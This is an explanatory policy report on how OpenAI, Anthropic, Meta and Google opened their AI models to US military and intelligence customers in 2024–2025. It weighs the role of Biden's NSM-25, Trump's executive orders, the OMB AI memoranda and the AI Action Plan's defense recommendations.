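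The old ban may not have restrained much in practice. In 2023 OpenAI had refused to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and a review of custom chatbots built on ChatGPT suggested that military staff were already using them for paperwork. Microsoft, a major defense contractor that had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, also resold the lab's software, so the Pentagon might have been able to get OpenAI's models through Microsoft even if OpenAI never signed a military contract.

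### Anthropic's exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic kept its broad prohibitions for ordinary customers but allowed different restrictions in individual contracts with governments. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), in effect from June 6, let it sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". It would do so only if it judged the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate.

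Anthropic barred all other customers from using Claude to design, produce or distribute weapons, or to pick out content for a government to censor. They also could not use it to track people without consent, and Anthropic named "battlefield management applications" among the forbidden examples. Police forces could use Claude for back-office work and some searches for missing people, but for little else.

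Anthropic described the first exceptions on June 26 in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. They let selected agencies use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence where the law allowed it. Anthropic's examples were work against human trafficking, the detection of secret influence or sabotage campaigns, and early warning of possible military activity, which could give diplomats time to prevent it. The bans on disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons remained. The exceptions covered only models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's own scale of model risk.

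In the same post, Anthropic announced that Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet were available in the marketplace that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, runs for US intelligence agencies, and in its GovCloud service. An intelligence agency could therefore have both permission to use the models and a way to get them four months before Biden signed NSM-25.

The government clause got little publicity at first. Anthropic's *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy*, which summarized the mid-2024 revision for customers, mentioned a clearer structure, extra requirements for high-risk uses and new disclosure rules, but not the clause. OpenAI and Anthropic both loosened their rules without waiting for a president's public endorsement, which suggests they didn't need one to make military or intelligence work acceptable.

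### Resellers and recruits before the signing

OpenAI's next steps were commercial. On October 17, a week before the memorandum was signed, Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, described OpenAI as seeking out uses it had forbidden a year earlier. To try to win Pentagon work, OpenAI had teamed up with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps agencies buy from private companies with little paperwork. In August, Microsoft and Palantir, a data-analysis company with mostly government and defense customers, had partnered to offer AI services to defense and intelligence agencies on classified systems. The offer centered on OpenAI's GPT-4.

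OpenAI was also hiring people with relevant experience. The week of Lazzaro's article, Dane Stuckey, who had been chief information security officer at Palantir, announced that he was taking the same job at OpenAI. Lazzaro acknowledged that this might be just another hire, but The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI had also recruited a former director of the National Security Agency to its board earlier that year. A sign of demand from the White House might encourage a lab to work with a reseller and hire experienced security staff, but OpenAI had done both before the memorandum came out.

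### OpenAI's statement on October 24

On the day Biden signed the memorandum, OpenAI (2024) published its approach to national security. The company called the memorandum "an important step forward" and agreed with Biden that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centers, all of which would help OpenAI with or without military customers.

OpenAI listed three government projects already under way. Besides the DARPA work, staff at the US Agency for International Development were using ChatGPT to reduce administrative work, and OpenAI had a bioscience research partnership with Los Alamos National Laboratory. The possible next steps it named were scientific research, logistics, translation and summarization, and studying and reducing harm to civilians. None of these next steps involved finding or attacking a target, and an agency could do several of them without reaching the Framework's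 high-impact category.

In October, OpenAI also restated that nobody could use its technology to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". In January, Felix had spoken of a ban on developing or using weapons. The October wording leaves out "using", but this looks like a summary rather than a new permission, since using a weapon nearly always means harming people or property.

OpenAI had decided to seek national security work well before October 24. It wrote that it had developed a framework for judging possible partnerships "over the past several months," and it already had a National Security team, which led a formal review of each proposed use with the Product Policy team.

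Toward the end of the statement, OpenAI credited the government, writing that the new White House framework "opens up the potential to support more national security work" consistent with its mission. Of the labs' public announcements in 2024, this came closest to saying that a directive had widened what a company would do. It fits the idea that a directive can make defense work look more legitimate, but OpenAI was writing about future work. It had removed its own ban in January, before either the memorandum or the Framework existed.

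OpenAI's promise of a careful review also left the company to judge its own restraint. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* reported that some experts already wondered whether the company would depart from its stated values, given its recent leadership changes and its plan to restructure as a for-profit business.

### Llama for defense contractors

By November 5, the day of the presidential election, Meta had publicly confirmed that US agencies working on defense and national security, and the companies supporting them, could use Llama. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, named 14 partners, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft.

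Some of them had already started. Lockheed Martin had built Llama into its internal AI system and was using it to write code and analyze data. Oracle was working on a tool that combined aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could diagnose faults faster. Scale AI, which prepares data and models for other companies, was adapting Llama to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Clegg gave no starting dates, but Lockheed Martin is unlikely to have chosen, tested and installed a model in the twelve days since the signing.

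Clegg did not mention NSM-25. He argued that a global standard for open-source AI would emerge whether or not the United States took part, and that American models should become that standard before Chinese ones did. Meyer (2024), in a Fortune newsletter, connected Meta's military push with its fight over open-source AI. He pointed out that open-source encryption software can fall under US export restrictions unless its makers publish it with no limits on further distribution, and wrote that Meta would not welcome the same rule for AI. A company that wants to keep officials from restricting its models has a good reason to make them useful to the military, and Meta would have had this reason without the memorandum.

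Expected revenue explains Meta's decision less well, at least directly. Clegg described Llama as "freely available". Contractors could run it on their own equipment, so Meta did not need to build a classified service or send cleared staff to operate one. Meta also gave similar access to governments and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to Engadget's *Meta opens its Llama AI models to government agencies for national security*.

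### Claude through Palantir and Amazon

On November 7, two weeks after the signing, Anthropic and Palantir announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud. The companies suggested tasks such as finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials make urgent decisions while leaving the authority to decide with those officials. The announcement listed no limits on use. Anthropic's June policy already allowed it to negotiate such limits with individual customers.

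The arrangement shows how a lab could reach classified users without first becoming an established contractor. Palantir ran Claude in an environment with Impact Level 6 accreditation, which few companies had and which the Pentagon's information systems agency grants under some of its strictest security rules. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) observed that companies that had already mastered the government's contracting requirements had an advantage. Anthropic shared in that advantage through its partners, so it did not need the simpler purchasing rules that Biden had asked for in NSM-25.

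Palantir also said that Claude had become available on its platform "earlier this month", which means between one and two weeks after the signing. An existing accreditation would have saved time, but three companies still had to agree on terms and connect the model to Palantir's software. They are much more likely to have started negotiating before October 24 than after it.

### OpenAI and Anduril

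OpenAI's partnership with Anduril, announced on December 4, went further than anything in its October list. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Partners With Anduril to Build AI for Anti-Drone Systems* (2024) called it the lab's most significant move yet into defense. Anduril (2024) said the companies would combine OpenAI's models with its own hardware and Lattice software to help forces detect, assess and respond to air attacks. They would train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and of operations against them. According to Anduril, the models would quickly combine urgent information and reduce the load on human operators.

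Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help protect American military personnel. The companies described its purpose as defensive and presented the models as an aid to people who had to make fast decisions. Still, the work is close to the limit of what OpenAI's rules allow. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and the companies also listed "legacy manned platforms", which would carry people, among the threats. OpenAI could answer that it only helped operators understand what was approaching and that Anduril's equipment did the rest. Suchman had rejected that kind of separation in January. She thought it disingenuous to contribute to a fighting system while claiming to have no part in weapons, because command and control are part of the same system.

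The partners justified the project by citing competition with China and did not mention NSM-25. They announced no government contract or sum of money. Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) described anti-drone systems as only the initial focus, so the partnership could later expand to other work.

### Timing and anticipation

The dates look like this when measured from the signing:

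| Date | Step | Distance from October 24, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| January 10, 2024 | OpenAI removes its ban on military uses | 288 days before |
| June 6, 2024 | Anthropic's policy with a government clause takes effect | 140 days before |
| June 26, 2024 | Anthropic announces exceptions for foreign intelligence analysis | 120 days before |
| August 2024 | Microsoft and Palantir offer GPT-4 on classified systems | 8 to 12 weeks before |
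| October 24, 2024 | OpenAI publishes its national security approach | Same day |
| By November 5, 2024 | Meta opens Llama to defense users | Within 12 days after |
| November 7, 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce their partnership | 14 days after |
| December 4, 2024 | OpenAI and Anduril announce their partnership | 41 days after |

NSM-25 probably did not set off a rush into defense, given the changes in the earlier rows and the preparation that the later deals required. The Anduril partnership is the least certain case, because the six weeks after the memorandum might have been enough to agree on a joint project that had yet to be carried out. But OpenAI had been looking for such work for months.

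The memorandum may still have influenced the labs before it was issued, because they had reason to expect it. Executive Order 14110 had announced in October 2023 that a directive on military and intelligence adoption of AI would follow, and OpenAI changed its policy about ten weeks later. *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Maher Bitar of the National Security Council staff previewed the memorandum in June 2024. Bitar said it would be "speaking to many audiences at once", and CSIS counts American AI companies among them. Anthropic also announced its exceptions in June.

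Lab executives had chances to hear more in private. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, Sullivan (2024) said he had met the heads of labs and cloud companies over the previous four years, and that the AI Safety Institute was learning from AI firms every day. In the White House's *Background Press Call* (2024), officials described about a year of policy work on the memorandum but did not mention showing companies a draft. Neither account connects the government's contact with companies to the purchasing provisions or to any lab's usage policy. OpenAI's same-day statement doesn't prove it had advance notice, since a company can write a short post in a few hours.

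Anticipation of the memorandum could explain a change made at almost any time after October 2023, so the explanation is weak without evidence that ties a lab's decision to the memorandum, such as a planning document or an executive's recollection. The companies gave other reasons in public. OpenAI cited DARPA in January, Anthropic cited the needs of public servants in June, and Clegg cited Chinese competition in November. In later principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI said its approach had evolved because of changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and the global threat environment. A company has little reason to advertise that it is chasing government money, but these public explanations are still better evidence than the order of dates alone.

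The memorandum may have had the smaller effect of changing when companies announced deals that were nearly ready. A lab that expected criticism might prefer to announce a deal just after the White House had urged agencies to adopt the lab's products. That would help explain three announcements in six weeks, though none of the executives involved gave this as a reason.

The election makes it harder to attribute the later deals to the memorandum. Axios noted that Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, was a prominent supporter of Trump, who had just won. The Palantir deal was almost certainly in preparation before anyone knew the result. By the time of the Anduril announcement, however, Biden had 47 days left in office, and OpenAI could not assume that his successor would keep NSM-25. It had more reason to expect that military demand would continue under either president. The Washington Times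 wrote in November that the change of administration was unlikely to slow the military's adoption of AI.

### The AI Rapid Capabilities Cell

That demand was already visible inside the Department of Defense. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in October 2024 that her team had a chatbot called CentGPT on a secret network. Its developers had used code from NIPRGPT, a chatbot that the Pentagon had approved for its unclassified network. Lazzaro cited her Fortune colleague Kali Hays, who had counted 83 active Pentagon contracts for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Each was worth between $4 million and $60 million, which implies a total of at least $332 million, although some of the figures may be contract ceilings. Hays found no contract in OpenAI's name, but its models could have reached the Pentagon through other companies on the list.

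In November 2023 the deputy defense secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said that most available systems were not yet mature enough to meet the department's ethical principles for AI. Task Force Lima spent 12 months examining hundreds of tasks to see where such tools might help. It sorted the tasks into 15 areas, some in combat functions and the rest in administration.

On December 11, 2024, the Pentagon closed its generative AI task force and launched the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to act on the task force's recommendations. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) would run the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon sunsets generative AI task force, launches rapid capabilities cell* reported the briefing by Radha Plumb, the head of the CDAO. The cell would quickly test how well frontier models worked and pass the successful ones to other parts of the department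 for wider use.

Plumb planned to spend $100 million on the first efforts. Four pilots of frontier AI with military commands and other parts of the department, run in 90-day stages, would receive $35 million. About $40 million would go to small-business research contracts, $20 million to computing power and protected test environments, and $5 million to quick experiments with users. Possible uses ranged from health records and legal work to operational planning, cyber operations, and weapons development and testing. Weapons development and testing would conflict with the rules OpenAI and Anthropic had kept, so a lab could join some pilots but still have to refuse others or renegotiate its terms.

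Plumb described her approach as "better brakes make faster trains", which is close to Sullivan's railroad comparison. The resemblance suggests that officials shared an argument about safety and speed, but it is weaker evidence that the memorandum produced the cell. DefenseScoop reported that the plan came out of Task Force Lima, which began work in 2023, and that the money came from the Pentagon's research budgets for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Fiscal 2024 had ended before Biden signed NSM-25.

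The sums were also small for companies of this size. The whole budget for the four frontier pilots was less than 0.3 percent of what Microsoft alone had invested in OpenAI. A lab that entered defense for the revenue must have been counting on much larger purchases later. The cell offered some hope of that, since it was meant to find products worth buying at scale, but Plumb could not say when any of them would be ready to deploy and did not name the companies that would supply the pilots' models.

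She expected to award the small-business contracts in mid-January 2025, open the first two test environments at about the same time, and open two more by the summer. The first 90-day pilots would still be running when Biden left office on January 20, so Trump's appointees would decide which ones led to lasting purchases.

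## January to June 2025: Trump revokes Biden's order and rewrites the agency rules

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) (Executive Order 14148) listed it among 78 Biden orders and memoranda to be revoked. Developers of very large models no longer had to report their training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department. But Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) points out that the revocation did not deal with what agencies had already done under Biden's order. M-24-10, M-24-18 and NSM-25 stayed in force for the time being.

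Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump told his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security to review everything officials had done under Biden's order. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy, as far as the law allowed. Until they could do so, they had to grant every exemption their existing rules permitted. The director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 60 days to revise the two Biden memoranda, and the advisers had 180 days, until July 22, to submit an action plan.

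The order did not tell any agency, including the Department of Defense, to buy AI, so it was a weaker signal of demand than NSM-25. A lab could still infer from it that the rules would loosen.

### NSM-25 survives two reviews

In Executive Order 14148, Trump told the national security adviser to review every national security memorandum Biden had issued, including NSM-25, and to recommend by March 6 which ones to rescind. The review under Executive Order 14179 probably covered NSM-25 as well, because Biden had written the memorandum to carry out section 4.8 of his revoked order.

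On March 14 Trump revoked 18 more Biden documents, listed in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. They included two national security memoranda, one on the foreign policy workforce and one on arms sales, but not NSM-25. In April, on Just Security's podcast episode *Trump’s AI Strategy Takes Shape*, the host Brianna Rosen described NSM-25 as still in place. Her guest Joshua Geltzer, formerly legal adviser to Biden's National Security Council, said the policy for national security agencies was in "wait and see mode". A new memorandum rescinded and replaced NSM-25 in June 2026, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

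Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies in Biden's memorandum, and noted that Trump could informally tell agency heads to stop work on some of them before he issued any formal document. The memorandum could therefore stay in force while officials ignored parts of it. Outsiders would have had trouble noticing, because Biden had not required agencies to publish the detailed progress reports that seven departments and offices owed the president by July 21, 2025. One of the seven, the US Agency for International Development, had stopped operating as a separate agency three weeks before that deadline.

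On April 3, Vought replaced M-24-10 with a new memorandum, M-25-21. Its footnote on national security systems mentions neither NSM-25 nor the Framework, although agencies were due to begin following the Framework's safeguards 19 days later. Vought may have left both out because their future was undecided, but the footnote would have given an agency lawyer little reason to think that anyone would enforce the April deadline.

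### The AI Safety Institute becomes CAISI

The testing tasks are easier to follow because the AI Safety Institute published some of its work. With its British counterpart, it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its October 2024 release and OpenAI's o1 before its release that December. Biden had asked for two such tests by April 22, 2025, so the institute had roughly met his request before he left office. NSM-25 cannot have prompted the Claude test, though, because Anthropic released the model two days before Biden signed the memorandum. In January 2025 the institute also published a second draft of its guidance for developers on preventing misuse of their models. Biden had asked for guidance on that subject within 180 days.

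On June 3, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, but he said CAISI would keep commercial AI systems secure.

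The AI Safety Institute kept most of its role after it was renamed CAISI. A presentation by NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, and said it would stay within NIST. Biden had given the institute almost the same role in section 3.3 of NSM-25. An interagency group that the institute had founded to test models for national security risks also continued. It started with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 it had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to an updated note on NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

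The list of risks did change. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that Lutnick wanted CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI. Biden's list in NSM-25 had also covered autonomous behavior and, where appropriate, risks to privacy, free expression and equal treatment. Shaw had predicted much of this in January. He expected Trump's appointees to drop work on bias first and thought the testing might survive because it was voluntary for companies.

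### M-25-21 and the single high-impact category

M-25-21 opens by telling agencies to take a "forward-leaning and pro-innovation approach" and cut bureaucratic restrictions. Its rules are structured much like Biden's. Agencies still had to assess and test risky AI before using it, monitor it afterward, train the staff who operated it, and stop using any system that could not meet the requirements.

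| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | Rights-impacting AI and safety-impacting AI | High-impact AI |
| Who may decide that a listed use is not risky | The chief AI officer | An appropriate official, who notifies the chief AI officer in writing |
| People affected by a decision | Notice, human review and, in many cases, a way to opt out | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
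| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for the safeguards | December 1, 2024 | April 3, 2026 |

Both versions apply the same test, whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, but Biden's category for rights carried additional duties. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), agencies had to look for and reduce unfair effects, watch for discrimination, tell people when AI had affected them, and maintain ways to opt out. When the two categories were merged, Vought dropped most of the duties meant to prevent bad decisions. He kept the right to a human review and an appeal, which helps a person after a bad decision, and required agencies to document possible effects on civil rights.

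Vought's list of presumed high-impact uses has 15 entries. Brookings noted that it drops two of Biden's examples, one on election infrastructure and one on copying a person's likeness without consent. The list still includes AI in attacks or active defense that could cause significant injury, but this does little to limit military AI because nearly all such systems would be national security systems, which the memorandum does not cover.

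Chief AI officers kept their posts, and every agency without one had 60 days to appoint one. Vought wanted them to "champion their agency's AI goals", which was mostly a change of emphasis, because Biden had already expected the same officers to promote AI as well as manage its risks. Vought made a more important change to who accepts the risk of a particular system. He told agencies to give that authority to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", and a footnote encouraged them to choose the person accountable for the project's results. That person understands the work best but also has the most to gain from approving the system, and the required review by someone else inside the agency is only a partial check.

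The pilot exemption could help a lab get a new product into an office quickly. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, people should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency must still apply the safeguards where practicable. Vought put no number on "limited scale and duration", so an agency could run a fairly large trial and still call it a pilot. But an ordinary chatbot for drafting and summarizing would rarely need the exemption, since its output is seldom the main basis for a serious decision.

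The test for granting waivers stayed essentially the same as in Biden's memorandum, M-24-10. Under that memorandum, a chief AI officer could waive a safeguard that would increase risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver. Several commentators misread the waivers in Trump's rules. The law firm Hunton listed them among the key differences from Biden's rules, Brookings treated the duty to publish them as new, and Langevin called the test for granting one broader than before. A more permissive attitude might still lead officers to grant more waivers under the same test.

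Vought gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements. That was 16 months after Biden's deadline, which had already passed when Vought issued the memorandum. (Brookings gives the new deadline as April 15 because it misdates the memorandum.)

### M-25-22 and the preference for American AI

Vought's second memorandum, M-25-22, replaced M-24-18, the Biden-era memorandum on purchasing. Both addressed competition and the cost of switching suppliers, but M-25-22 gave more detailed remedies. For example, Vought encouraged agencies to favor vendors with public, uniform prices and to be wary of minimum-spending requirements and exclusive discounts. He also gave the General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, 200 days to build an internal library of contract clauses and negotiated prices. Under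 Biden, OMB had only encouraged the agency to explore something similar.

The most visible addition was a policy to "buy American" and maximize the use of AI "developed and produced in the United States". Vought did not say how much of a product had to be American, which matters because a model may run on Taiwanese-made chips or be built on a Chinese open model. The preference put foreign developers at a disadvantage but gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI little advantage over one another, since all five are American.

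For almost six months in 2025, no OMB memorandum specifically on buying AI applied to new solicitations. Biden's general purchasing rules covered solicitations issued from March 23, but Vought rescinded them 11 days later, on April 3. Vought's replacement rules covered only solicitations issued from September 30. Ordinary procurement law still applied in between, as did M-25-21's rules on using AI. But a lab that won a civilian contract that summer might never have been subject to either president's detailed terms on testing and switching vendors.

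### Continuity and its critics

Brookings, a Washington think tank, concluded in May 2025 that "the continuity between the memos is more striking than the change". It traced the approach to Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in 2020 and which set out principles for trustworthy AI in government. Biden turned such principles into binding safeguards, and Vought kept the chief AI officers, the governance boards, the lists of AI uses and most of the required tests. Agencies could therefore keep using the staff and procedures they had put in place under Biden. Geltzer, who had served under Biden, agreed. He said the new memos put a bit more weight on speed, but that it would be "a caricature" to say they had no guardrails.

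Langevin criticized the rewritten rules in March 2026, after agencies had worked under them for nearly a year. She accepted that many of the earlier requirements had survived, but objected that Vought had left each agency to decide how to meet them, so protection would depend on an agency's money and staff. She compared the plans that four agencies had published. The Department of Homeland Security had its own system for identifying high-risk AI and a formal waiver process, while the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body whose work affects people on probation and parole, was still writing its procedures.

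Langevin's examples show that agencies prepared unevenly, but they do not prove that Vought's memorandum was the cause. She cites 2023 research which found that agencies had verifiably carried out fewer than 40 percent of the actions required by earlier federal AI policies. She also found that Homeland Security and the General Services Administration had not disclosed whether they had issued any waivers, though the deadline to publish them was still three weeks away when she wrote.

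Both views have merit because they compare different things. Brookings looked mainly at offices and procedures, which hardly changed. Langevin gave more weight to protections for people affected by decisions, which became weaker. A lab selling a general-purpose model would have noticed the continuity more, because it still had to answer questions about testing, data and performance, and its customer was still under instructions to use more AI.

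### Indirect effects on defense

Vought excluded national security systems from both memoranda, as Biden's budget office had done. The Department of Defense still had to follow the memoranda for its ordinary business systems, so Rosen was wrong to say on the podcast that neither applied to the department at all.

The memoranda could still have influenced classified work indirectly. In NSM-25, the White House had said that the Framework should be as consistent as possible with M-24-10 "and any successor OMB policies". M-25-21 was a successor, so officials could have cited it as a reason to loosen the Framework. Brookings suggested a second route, through the companies, since vendors rarely keep separate standards for public and private customers. A lab that prepared documents and contract terms for a civilian agency could reuse some of them at the Pentagon. Neither route would have instructed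 anyone to buy a frontier model for military use.

### The April orders on acquisition

Trump dealt with military purchasing more directly in Executive Order 14265, signed on April 9, 2025. He gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 60 days to submit a plan for faster acquisition. The plan had to give first preference to commercial products and a general preference to "other transaction" agreements and similar fast routes. Trump also told officials to prioritize these methods immediately in pending contracts, where the law allowed.

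Two more orders followed within about a week. In Executive Order 14275, Trump gave officials 180 days to cut the Federal Acquisition Regulation down to provisions required by statute or necessary for sound purchasing. Executive Order 14271 made it harder for agencies to commission a custom product when a commercial one would meet the need. To buy the custom product, a contracting officer had to get a senior official's approval, supported by market research and a price analysis.

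None of the three orders singles out AI, but together they suited the labs. Labs sell finished commercial models, and under these orders officials needed more justification to pay a traditional contractor to build a custom one. Companies with smaller legal teams also benefit when the standard rules are shorter or do not apply.

In NSM-25, Biden had asked a working group to send proposals for simpler AI purchasing to the Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council by May 22, 2025. By then the council was already rewriting the whole acquisition regulation under Trump's orders, so any proposals from the group would have arrived during a much larger project with a different purpose.

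The April orders mostly reinforced existing policy. Congress had told agencies in 1994 to prefer commercial products. The Pentagon already made heavy use of other transaction agreements, and Hegseth had instructed it in March to prefer them for software. The orders made delay harder to justify and gave contracting officers political cover, but a lab with a willing customer at the Pentagon could have signed the same kind of agreement in 2024.

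### Google drops its pledge on weapons and surveillance

On February 4, 2025, while officials were reviewing Biden's policies, Google removed from its AI principles a list of applications it had promised not to pursue. The list covered weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, technologies likely to cause overall harm, and anything contrary to international law and human rights.

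Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had published the list in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Maven program. He wrote at the time that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Since December 2022, Google had also shared a Pentagon cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion, with Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. So the 2025 change widened what Google might do for the Pentagon, which was already a customer.

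Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. They also wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology, used by billions of people, since Google wrote the first version of the principles. In place of the list, Google promised human oversight, respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and a case-by-case judgment of whether the likely benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

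The evidence that either president's directive influenced Google is weak. Hassabis and Manyika's argument about rival powers is close to the one Biden made in NSM-25, which would fit the idea that a directive can make defense work more respectable. But they cited neither directive, and American technology executives had been making the same argument for years. The timing adds little. Google acted three months after NSM-25 and 12 days after Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which contained no promise of defense sales. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all made room for national security customers, and Google's old list would have been a handicap in competing with them under either president.

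### What the labs asked for

The labs also tried to shape the directives. On February 6 the White House invited public comments on the action plan that Trump had ordered, and by the March 15 deadline it had received more than 10,000. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all sent proposals. Many of their requests were unrelated to government sales, such as those for more electricity for data centers, relief from state laws, or the right to train on copyrighted material. Three of the four also asked the government to improve how it buys AI.

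Anthropic replied first, on March 6. It wanted the administration to identify every task in which government employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI where it would help. It asked OMB to remove budget and procurement obstacles, and wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to use their existing powers to buy AI faster. It also proposed quicker security clearances for people in the industry and regular channels, some of them classified, between labs and intelligence agencies. These two proposals came in a section on protecting labs from spies, but staff with clearances are just as useful to a company that wants to sell to classified users. Anthropic also asked the administration to preserve the AI Safety Institute, which Lutnick did three months later under another name.

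OpenAI's letter of March 13 was more specific about security approvals. The company complained that federal employees, especially in national security, used AI far too little, and blamed slow accreditation, limits on testing and inflexible purchasing. It proposed a temporary waiver from FedRAMP that would let agencies try a product with real data, relying on ordinary commercial security audits while the vendor worked toward full approval. OpenAI also suggested that the government and industry develop custom models for national security, trained on classified data.

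Google asked for simpler accreditation and procurement across the government, including the defense and intelligence agencies. Because it competes with Microsoft and Amazon for federal cloud customers, it also wanted agencies to make it easier to move data between suppliers. Meta focused more on defending open models, which it presented as essential to staying ahead of China. Clegg had made the same argument when he opened Llama to defense users in November.

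These submissions show that the labs were trying to shape government policy as well as responding to it. By March 2025 at least three labs were urging the government to buy more of what they sold, and two of them said the national security agencies should adopt AI faster. If a later directive granted those requests, it would be partly a result of the labs' interest in government customers, not the original cause of it.

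The labs' influence on that spring's documents is harder to judge. In M-25-21, Vought told agencies to update their security rules and mentioned continuous authorization for AI, which would ease one of OpenAI's complaints. But his deadline for revising the memoranda fell only 11 days after OpenAI sent its letter, and officials must have had drafts well before then. Simpler purchasing was also an old Republican cause with many supporters besides the labs. The labs had a better chance of influencing the action plan, which Trump's advisers continued writing until July.

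## July to December 2025: the AI Action Plan and the order on ideological neutrality

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, a day after it was due to reach Trump. It carries the names of Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, Trump's advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security, respectively. The plan covers subjects from power plants to export controls. For a lab that wanted government customers, the important parts were five actions for the Department of Defense and a proposal to give frontier language models to every federal employee who could benefit from them.

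None of this was an order, and the five defense actions have no deadlines or budgets. They also don't name an office to carry them out, not even the Pentagon's AI office (the CDAO), as DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025) pointed out.

Trump signed three executive orders that day to put parts of the plan on a timetable. They covered permits for data centers, exports of American AI, and ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, noted that the orders set targets and timelines, but that it was unclear how agencies would carry out many of the plan's recommendations. Only the order on bias added new terms to labs' contracts with the government.

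The White House could also ignore its own recommendations. By July 2026, its handling of security vulnerabilities had departed from the plan, according to *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* (Whitford and Dress, 2026).

### Five actions for the Department of Defense

The AI Action Plan called for the armed forces to "aggressively adopt" AI, both in combat and in back offices. To that end, it first recommended that the Department of Defense identify the skills its people needed to use AI at scale, then set up programs to teach them.

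They also wanted an "AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground". Proving grounds are usually large areas of empty land where armed forces test weapons. A virtual one would presumably rely on simulation. The first step was only to work out what the facility would need, but this included geographic requirements, so the advisers may have had physical sites in mind as well.

The action that could affect sales most concerns workflows, the series of steps an organization follows to do a job. The department would sort and evaluate the workflows in its main functions and list its priorities for automation. Once it had automated one successfully, it should "strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. Suppose clerks at a depot check each request for spare parts, look up the stock and write the order. If a model took over those steps for good, the department would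 need the model every day and would gradually lose the staff who could do the job without it.

That would give a lab steadier business than a pilot project. It would also make the lab harder to replace, and Vought had tried to prevent that kind of dependence in his April purchasing rules. The advisers did not define success, so an office could make a change permanent without first showing that the model made fewer mistakes than the clerks.

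The AI Action Plan also recommended agreements with cloud companies and other owners of computing equipment that would give the Defense Department priority access in a national emergency. Frontier models run in data centers that also serve commercial customers, and a war could sharply increase military demand. A lab could then gain military business but lose some of the computing capacity it rents to serve its other customers.

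The last defense action would turn the Senior Military Colleges into centers for AI research and training. These colleges, such as the Citadel and Texas A&M, train cadets but are separate from the service academies at West Point and Annapolis. Students in every major would have access to courses on using AI, developing it and managing the equipment it runs on.

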